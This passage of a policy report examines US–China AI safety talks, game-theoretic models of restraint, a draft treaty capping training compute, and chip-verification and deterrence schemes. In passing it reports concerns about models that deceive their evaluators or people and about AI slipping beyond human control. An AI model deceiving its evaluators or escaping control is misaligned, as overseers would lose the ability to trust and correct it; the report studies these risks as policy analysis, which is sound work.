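The writers also want to change who takes part in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts beside the senior officials. In July they repeated a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and worried that his presence would make the first meeting political. Xiao describes the underlying problem as an "expertise-authority gap", in which people in companies, universities and specialist safety groups know most about the newest risks, while governments have the authority to manage a national crisis. Sun would give think tanks, scholars and retired officers a larger role in preparing official talks. Liu wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because most of the strongest American models are closed to outside inspection.

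The task went to He Lifeng and Bessent. They have the authority needed to close the gap Xiao describes, but neither government has said publicly which technical experts would support them. As economic officials, the two may also find it harder to keep safety separate from trade. Sheehan would end talks if China offered more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, because he thinks a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly.

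### What experts from both countries already agree on

Experts from the two countries have had far more practice discussing AI with each other, through unofficial talks, than their governments have. CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, according to the Chinese edition of Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Each side has also published three studies of AI terms. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) says such talks cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and confidence-building measures. She has seen many experts on both sides share similar concerns regardless of their politics.

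Her testimony is first-hand, but she has an interest in the success of these talks, and people who join them are probably more worried about AI risk than most officials. The participants' written proposals are better evidence. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in the CISS–Brookings dialogue, published recommendations in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson wants humans to have sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit bans on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

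The two proposals are similar, which suggests that experts can agree on fairly specific limits, but neither government has endorsed either proposal. Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the same term for different levels of autonomy. A participant still had to ask for this after seven years of meetings, which shows how slowly experts agree on even one definition.

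Scientists have gone further on technical questions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety. It grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries on 18 and 19 May, a few days after Trump left Beijing. The contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell sat on the steering committee with Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

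The central idea is that rivals have "areas of mutual interest", in which sharing research does them little harm and protects them all. The contributors compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. They think companies and governments may benefit from sharing their thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also call for shared incident reporting and secure facilities where outsiders can test models. They want research on hardware that would let a company or state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets. A companion report on AI agents adds ten principles, including interruptibility, meaning that people can stop an agent while it is working.

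This common ground is substantial and covers much of Xiao's list, but it is agreement on what to study. The contributors say that their consensus is not a policy document, and they exclude sensitive intellectual property from the area of mutual interest. The listed contributors include people from the British, Japanese and Korean government safety institutes and from a Chinese state research academy, but no one from CAISI, the American institute.

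Governments would next have to share tests for dangerous skills without teaching the skills. Sheehan suggests weighing each method's effect on safety against its effect on capability, and gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Washington should probably want even an adversary to adopt such a technique. Real methods don't come with such figures, so officials on both sides would often have to guess.

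### When restraint pays: an illustrative example

A simple game shows what "minimal" restraint can and cannot achieve. Two governments each choose whether to hold back or push on. Holding back might mean waiting for an investigation before retaliating, or delaying the deployment of a new system. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one government, and the other faces the same payoffs.

| This government's choice | The other holds back | The other pushes on |
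|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Push on | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best when both hold back (a payoff of 4) and worst when it holds back alone (0). It gets 3 if it pushes on while the other holds back, and 2 if both push on. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. Its expected payoff is 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from pushing on. Holding back is therefore at least as good as pushing on when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

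A government that puts the chance at one half will therefore push on, because it expects 2.5 from pushing on and 2 from restraint. If both governments reason like this, each gets 2 when it could have had 4, although neither wanted to exploit the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A declaration of restraint doesn't change the calculation much. A government that plans to push on gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival holds back, so it has reason to make the same declaration as an honest government.

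Now suppose that holding back alone is less damaging and has a payoff of 1.5. The expected payoff from restraint becomes 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 2.5*p* + 1.5. Restraint is at least as good as pushing on when 2.5*p* + 1.5 ≥ *p* + 2, so *p* need only be at least 1/3. The same government that put the chance at one half will now hold back, because it expects 2.75 from restraint and 2.5 from pushing on. It trusts its rival no more than before, but being wrong about the rival would do it less harm.

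The best argument for keeping restraint minimal is that small steps need less trust, because they expose a government to less harm. A government that waits an hour for technical evidence before answering a cyberattack may lose something if the attack was deliberate, but much less than one that has given up the means to respond. If the payoff from holding back alone were 2 or more, restraint would be worthwhile at any value of *p*. Sheehan's parallel action assumes that many safety measures are worthwhile whatever the other side does. For example, a developer that tests its model for dangerous skills protects its own country even if no Chinese or American competitor does the same.

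The result changes if a government could gain a great deal by pushing on alone. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the rest of the original table stays the same, the expected payoff from pushing on is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. Restraint would do at least as well only if 4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2, which requires *p* to be at least 2, and no probability can exceed 1. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma: even a government certain that its rival would hold back would push on, taking 5 and leaving the rival with 0. Raising the payoff for holding back alone to 1.5 doesn't change this, because restraint then yields 2.5*p* + 1.5, which is still less than 3*p* + 2 at every value of *p*.

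Governments face this choice repeatedly, which can restore restraint. Suppose each holds back until the other pushes on, after which both push on permanently. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to each round compared with the one before. By always holding back, it gets 4 in every round, worth 4/(1 − *d*) in total. By pushing on, it gets 5 once and 2 from then on, worth 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/3. If the rival needs an extra round to discover the breach, the condition becomes 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*², and *d* must be at least about 0.58. Slow detection therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, which is one reason some experts want verified limits.

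The real payoff of pushing on is probably nearer 3 for some steps and nearer 5 for others. A government gains little by retaliating for an accident, so small acts of restraint in a crisis may be possible despite deep distrust. It could gain far more by training a decisively better model while its rival paused. Chris McGuire, a former American official, describes this temptation in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, saying that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that expects the winner to dominate permanently may also see no later rounds in which it could be punished for abandoning restraint. Minimal restraint is therefore a plausible way to avoid accidental escalation but a much weaker way to slow a race.

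### Is the idea specific enough?

A critic could fairly call the phrase "a minimal space for rationality" empty. No government admits to being irrational, and in the version of the game with a payoff of 5, pushing on is the rational choice. The phrase may also be circular. If cooperation depends on both sides being willing, and observers can judge that willingness only by whether the two sides cooperate, no event could prove the claim wrong.

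Xiao's later writing gives the best reply, because it turns the phrase into actions officials could take. In September she proposed contact points for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies, a joint technical working group, lists of infrastructure that neither side should attack, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations. *Beyond the AI Race* adds joint or separate exercises in which the two countries rehearse a system failure that one of them misreads. An observer can see whether governments do any of these. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes plans by Bessent for the Shenzhen talks that overlap with her proposals.

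Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find from past dialogues that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They use the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea, as a model. By these standards, the 2026 AI dialogue has done poorly on regularity so far, because its late-November session is unconfirmed, and its link to the trade talks makes a narrow scope harder to keep.

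The reply is less convincing about what happens during a crisis. Contact points give officials someone to call, but Xiao doesn't say what a government should refrain from doing while it waits for an answer, or for how long. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A general commitment to be reasonable would be easy to forget under that pressure.

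### Can cooperation come before trust?

Xiao's own account of Chinese diplomacy raises a more awkward objection. She writes in the March essay that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust, while China more commonly sees trust as a precondition of cooperation. When distrust is deep, China often sees more risk than benefit in formal cooperation on a sensitive technology. If this is right, we would expect Beijing to refuse the kind of cooperation she recommends.

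She answers in the essay that AI is changing this logic, because it is so unpredictable and spreads so fast that countries can't wait until they trust each other. This argument explains why Beijing should change its mind, but it doesn't show that Beijing has. In her later work, she also sounds less confident that countries can cooperate without trust. *Beyond the AI Race* describes trust as essential for stability, and in September she wrote that progress in official talks would probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

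The best reply distinguishes two kinds of trust. Strategic trust is a belief that the other country means well in general. Cooperation on a narrow task requires only a belief that the other side will do that task, such as answer a call or describe an accident honestly, because lying would harm it too. Small exchanges need little of this confidence at the start and may create more. Xiao suggests this when she writes that familiarity between experts could rebuild a minimal level of trust. The lower threshold of 1/3 in the game represents the same idea, since a government still needs some expectation that its rival will hold back, but only a modest one.

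Beijing's conduct in 2026 fits this reading better than a strict rule that trust must come first. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while still arguing with Washington over chips and claims that Chinese companies had copied American models. Bessent likewise said the understanding on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times. However, agreeing to a channel is easier than using it, and China has not yet had to disclose an embarrassing accident through this one.

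As part of minimal confidence, Xiao also advises governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which her American allies would dispute. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the safety talks, and many of the Americans whose support is needed for the talks want the controls tightened. If Beijing considers a pause in restrictions the minimum, American officials may see it as the kind of bargain that Sheehan would reject.

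### The parts of a capacity for restraint

Willingness to hold back is harder to observe than the means of doing so. A near-accident shows what those means are. According to the Chinese site Huxiu, which cites a CNN report, an American military intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and said it was baseless, and the military called off the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment and this account is second-hand, so the details may be wrong.

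If the account is accurate, the Americans avoided a confrontation because they had time to look again, someone who could stop the operation by objecting, and access to the underlying facts. They did not need to call Beijing, but if the boarding had gone ahead, they would also have needed a channel to explain the mistake.

| Part | What an outsider could look for | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
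| Time to decide | A rule that officials wait for human review before they retaliate, and exercises that measure how long the review takes | Bessent described no minimum time for review when he announced the Shenzhen understanding |
| Authority to stop | Named people who can halt an operation, a deployment or a training run, with someone always on duty | Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. Neither country's rules give an independent evaluator a lasting place inside an AI laboratory |
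| Information | A duty on companies to report serious incidents quickly, and government staff able to investigate them | Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, says both countries would first need national reporting systems for major companies |
| A channel that someone answers | Contact points, an agreed threshold for alerts and regular test calls | Both governments have agreed to create a channel, and neither has announced that it is open |

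The two countries' systems differ most in who has the authority to intervene while a company is developing a model. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, discussed this in an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 calls for developers to validate safety during training and lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, but it is only guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, although regulators can then examine how a company trained the underlying model. In the United States, Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with employee-like access, but no regulation required this when Zhao spoke in September.

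Incident information and the channel that carries it depend on each other. In VOA's report on the incident channel, Triolo says that once companies were reporting to the two governments, the governments would have to agree on a threshold for alerts and would probably need technical staff. Sisson adds that if an incident affected nuclear command systems, the message should reach both leaders quickly. A channel that connects only diplomats would meet neither need, because the diplomat who answered might not understand the incident or know whom to alert.

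Each government can create most of these means by itself. It can train investigators, decide who may stop an operation, and require companies to report accidents. Sheehan's parallel action would therefore supply much of what Xiao's restraint requires, and the two governments would have to work together only on the channel.

Time for human review is harder for one country to secure alone. Liao says that China's army wants AI in order to decide faster than its adversaries, and an American commander who expected this would be reluctant to accept a slower process. Pausing for human review is the least harmful form of restraint when an alarm is false, but it may be the most harmful when the alarm is real. Officials have to decide whether to pause without knowing if the alarm is real.

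## The case for negotiated limits, and how they could be enforced

A pause for human review helps once something has gone wrong. Some AI researchers and company employees think the main danger arises earlier, when a developer trains a system that nobody will be able to control. They believe the United States and China need limits on AI development itself, and ways to check that both countries comply.

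### Why warnings may not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) borrow a simple model of AI safety from the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's safety range covers the systems it can build or release safely. Its capability frontier is the most capable system it has built or released so far. Development becomes dangerous when the frontier moves beyond the safety range. A developer can use tests and forecasts to see this coming, but that helps little if it can't stop.

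The same reasoning applies to governments. An incident channel and a shared set of tests would help Washington and Beijing identify a dangerous system in advance. But that warning would not prevent a disaster if each government let its companies carry on for fear that the other would.

A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less about safety when any given level of capability arrives. People who favour racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such models may help, but list dangers that better engineering can't remove, such as a war to stop a rival from getting ahead or the misuse of a perfectly obedient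 system. Dealing with those dangers takes laws and negotiations, which better models can speed up only so much.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. The signatories warned that AI might soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and urged the U.S. government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. The signatories know the technology first-hand, but they didn't say how to set or enforce the pace. Their employers also have something to gain, since a slowdown that bound every company would protect those in the lead.

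Dario Amodei was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. American companies could take the first two without Beijing. But Amodei would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, so any longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

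Center for American Progress turned pacing into an agenda for the September talks. It wanted the two governments to:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- define which threats from frontier AI are serious enough to justify slowing down
- create a working group on pacing, and announce when it would meet
- declare that research on keeping AI under human control should be public
- issue a joint presidential statement on loss of control

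The governments agreed to set up an incident channel, similar to the red phone, and to hold another exchange by November. Neither has announced anything on the other proposals, which bear more directly on the pace of development. The fourth proposal would be the easiest for one country to carry out alone. The think tank argues that American laboratories might gain from publishing their control methods even if Chinese ones did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide.

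### When racing stops paying

The usual argument for racing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every mental task. Its supporters think AGI may arrive soon, that the first country to control it could dominate all the others, and that a rival is already trying or soon will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express this view as a set of payoffs, then change the numbers as they add objections. The payoffs below are for one country, and the other faces the same ones.

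| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The second set makes a race worse for both countries, but each would still choose to race.

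The third set lowers the payoff for winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another, and a large lead would be hard to keep because rivals can steal models, copy them or sabotage the data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

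Their case therefore depends on the final set of payoffs, in which mutual restraint is more valuable because cooperation makes AI safer and may ease military tension. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt, like the first game in the previous section, and a government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, so that figure is illustrative. Verification could raise each government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back, and enforcement could make racing alone less attractive.

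The numbers also imply that a country certain that its rival intends to race should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to endorse this conclusion, partly because human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. They also think such certainty is unrealistic, since a country that races gives its rival a reason to do the same.

### A draft agreement in detail

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) outline a possible full system of limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would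 justify this. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least that much chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer makes while training a model. It measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

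| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |
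| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owner must keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, or AI chips better | Any | Controlled or banned |

These limits are very low. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the level of the ban. Scher and colleagues say developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't improve them much.

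Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict this before training. They therefore limit the number of training operations instead, with a wide margin because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this continued for a little over four years, 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so the limits would soon have very little effect.

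This is why the draft restricts research as well as training, which its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea. Their precedent is the U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. Whether that rule is constitutional is still unsettled. A ban on AI research would be harder to apply, because the relevant knowledge is already spread across companies and universities.

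An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that tracks chips and inspects facilities. The technical body's director-general could change a limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Either country could block a necessary tightening of the rules as well as a dangerous loosening. If one of them came under suspicion, the council would have no neutral majority to judge the case. The draft partly allows for this by supporting each country's use of its own intelligence services to check on the other.

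Taiwan's status is a harder political problem to solve. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to the one Taiwan has with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

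The other problem is withdrawal. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Neither power seems likely to do this during a dispute serious enough to end the agreement. The drafters admit that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

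### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants such an agreement yet. They describe six stages that could lead to one, which they offer as an illustration, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two presidents would issue a declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and both countries would begin to track chips. In the second, the two governments would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and test verification in the third stage, and bring the agreement into force in the fourth. The last two stages cover doing the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then building it.

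The first two stages look much like the limited cooperation that Xiao Qian and Matt Sheehan recommend. The incident channel planned in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. In the near term, supporters of limits and supporters of minimal restraint could back many of the same measures. They differ over whether those measures are enough and how long the two countries can safely spend on them. Scher and colleagues fear that delay will let chips spread more widely and give governments time to build secret facilities. They also expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

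In ChinaTalk, the former U.S. diplomat Jay Kimmel describes another proposal, Plan A, under which the two countries would agree to declare their computing power and to pause AI training by 2029. He calls such scenarios "wide-eyed". The declaration resembles the MIRI draft's register of chips. The deadline is more demanding, because it leaves about three years for negotiations that the two governments have not begun.

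Belfield proposes national regulation, monitored by an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Countries would have to meet the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. Belfield would regulate large training runs rather than ban them, as the MIRI draft would. This makes his plan easier to accept but less useful to anyone who thinks the next generation of models may be uncontrollable. The plan also assumes that access to foreign chips is a strong incentive, which will be true for China only as long as its own industry can't supply what it needs.

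### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would start by counting chips. New chips are the easiest to follow because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers, while many steps in AI chipmaking depend on one to three companies. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre where its owner installs it.

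Chips already in use are harder to find. Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to locate its clusters and submit a register of their sites, chip types and serial numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. National authorities could search sales records and question data-centre builders. Foreign intelligence services could look for unusual buildings and power use, and whistleblowers might report some of the clusters these searches miss.

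How much a government could hide depends on the cluster's size. The middle column below shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size is to find. The times are calculated from their assumption about chip efficiency and leave out practical limits such as memory. The last column uses 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging threshold for extra government scrutiny.

| Hidden chips (H100s) | How hard they are to find | Time to reach the 10²⁴ ban | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
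|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Quite difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A government that hid 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks, and might not be caught. A much larger training run on the same chips would take years, unless the government also had better methods. This kind of verification looks reasonably good at exposing a secret project on the largest scale, but poor at enforcing the draft's actual limit. Negotiators could set the first limits at a level they can monitor. The test ban treaty of 1963 similarly left out underground nuclear tests because they were so hard to detect.

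Once inspectors had found the chips, they would need to determine whether data centres were training new models or only running existing ones, which the draft allows. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could make it impractical by allowing only slow connections between chips. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or ask an operator to declare its work and then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Belfield describes a method that sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared job, and the auditor does not learn what the job is.

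Research leaves the least physical evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. American and Chinese officials would interview some of them, track where they work and place auditors in certain organisations. But a researcher can test an idea on a few chips, and a government that wanted to hide a discovery could tell its scientists not to reveal it.

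### The secrets inspectors would see

Before a monitored training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. The draft lets inspectors examine this material under supervision and forbids them to remove any of it. But an expert who has read a competitor's code can remember the main idea without a copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call accidental disclosure a central obstacle to many kinds of verification, and want researchers to find methods that prove compliance while revealing as little else as possible.

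Military and intelligence data centres pose a greater problem, since many of them have more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, with more automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners, even though a government would most likely hide a forbidden project at one of these sites. Scher and colleagues list it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier for other countries to disable if their owner breaks the rules, but for the same reason a Chinese or American general might see the register of sites as a list of targets.

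### Which methods are ready

Inspectors, cameras, seals and power meters already exist. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and inspectors have placed over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Chips that can report reliably on their own use are much less advanced. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The study estimates that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government, though weaker versions might take only months.

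As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still gave two to five more years as their best estimate, which means between late 2027 and late 2030. Producing new chips with the mechanisms built in might then take another four years, although the drafters hope engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or make sure the chips stayed switched off. Meeting Plan A's 2029 deadline would therefore probably require on-site inspectors in both countries.

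These estimates assume that existing models can't contribute much to building superintelligence, which is becoming less plausible. Scher and colleagues wrote that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that existing models aren't doing dangerous work. They considered this acceptable given what models seemed able to do in August 2025. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading laboratory had said that AI was already helping to automate the development of its successors. Inspectors might now have to monitor existing models too, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be.

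### Threats in place of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a government that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks if necessary, and by bombing the data centres as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would start such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think these threats would cost less and fail less often than a race.

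MAIM has the advantage that neither side has to trust the other or let in an inspector. But a government has to know what its rival is building before it can decide to attack, so secrecy, which is already dangerous under a treaty, could start a war under MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a data centre is training a breakthrough system, perhaps because its rival has begun to hide its work, and fires missiles at it.

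The milder forms of sabotage may also stop working. AI companies will probably improve their security, and could use their own models to find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks failed, only the threat of missiles would remain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states have rarely done severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, even in wartime, although that record predates the much stronger AI hacking tools of 2026. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond to the worry about escalation by treating physical attack as a last resort. Their critics reply that whether it remains a last resort depends on how well the other methods work, which nobody can know in advance.

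Deterrence also requires both governments to believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and that the other would attack to stop it. A leader who believed neither might go ahead without realising the danger. As methods improve, developers will need fewer chips in fewer large buildings, so there will be less to threaten. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to slow AI down for a while at best. They leave open whether governments should try it, because a race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and they can't say which danger is greater.

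Treaties and threats overlap. The MIRI draft treaty relies on diplomacy and sanctions to deal with violations, but if those fail, it allows other members to disrupt the violating country's work. Against a nuclear power, this is much the same threat as MAIM. The treaty would add a common definition of a violation, better information about whether one had occurred, and a process for settling disputes before anyone attacked.

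### Would Beijing open its data centres?

People who have negotiated with China tend to doubt that it would accept inspections. Kimmel thinks Beijing may see a deal on limits as a disguised attempt to hold China back, and notes that it has been reluctant to offer the openness that older arms control agreements depend on. China appears to be building towards nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating while it is behind. Kimmel expects Beijing to treat AI the same way.

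The terms of the MIRI draft give Beijing some reason for this suspicion. Both countries could keep running their existing models but could not train better ones, so if the United States were ahead when the agreement began, it would stay ahead until the limits were lifted. Scher and colleagues nonetheless count the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks, since American companies could no longer extend it. Each government could therefore conclude that the agreement favoured the other.

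Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the official AI dialogue. Seven of the experts were former U.S. officials who had taken part in talks with China, and the other six worked in Track II talks or AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about almost every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through his own professional contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide. Its results still suggest that people become less optimistic about such talks after taking part in official ones.

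Supporters of limits answer with evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring and emergency response systems. China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Some Chinese scientists have gone further. Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, signed a 2023 call to pause the largest AI experiments. His colleague Andrew Yao has warned of "existential risks" from models that learn to deceive people.

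MIRI selected these quotations to support the kind of agreement its staff had drafted, and most of them are very general. The scientists' warnings are more specific, but scientists don't decide what inspectors may see. Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is compatible with a treaty, but also with stricter domestic rules and no foreign inspectors. Kimmel warns that Chinese officials may use words such as "secure" and "controllable" to mean protection from foreign threats.

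A post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, reveals more about what Beijing might want in return. Many observers read it as a list of conditions for the September talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster wanted the two sides to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and raised the possibility of jointly testing and regulating truly harmful capabilities. It also insisted that any rules bind American companies equally and that outside auditors examine Anthropic. The think tank sees an opening here, although the post did not offer audits of any Chinese company.

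The Center for American Progress also appeals to the Communist Party's interest in staying in power. An uncontrollable AI that caused chaos across China would threaten the party's rule, and Beijing may well think that such a system is more likely to come from a hurried American laboratory than from a Chinese one. It would then have good reason to want inspectors in California, and would presumably have to admit Americans to data centres in China in return.

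Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply more generally that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, and that governments' incentives will change once they understand that even the winner of a race could lose control. The second point may be right, but it is a prediction about what leaders will come to believe, while the negotiators' doubts are based on China's behavior so far.

The two governments could test those doubts sooner with a smaller request, that each tell the other where its large data centres are. Scher and colleagues think governments could take this step today. Intelligence services probably know most of the sites already, so confirming them would reveal little. If Beijing or Washington refused even that, there would be little point in asking either to let inspectors read its companies' code.

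## What each government puts ahead of cooperation

American and Chinese officials both say they want to reduce the dangers of AI, but each government has a higher priority. Washington wants to stay ahead of China, while Beijing wants equal standing and resists rules it had no part in writing. Each will judge even a small disclosure, such as the location of its data centres, by how it affects that priority.

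### Washington's lead

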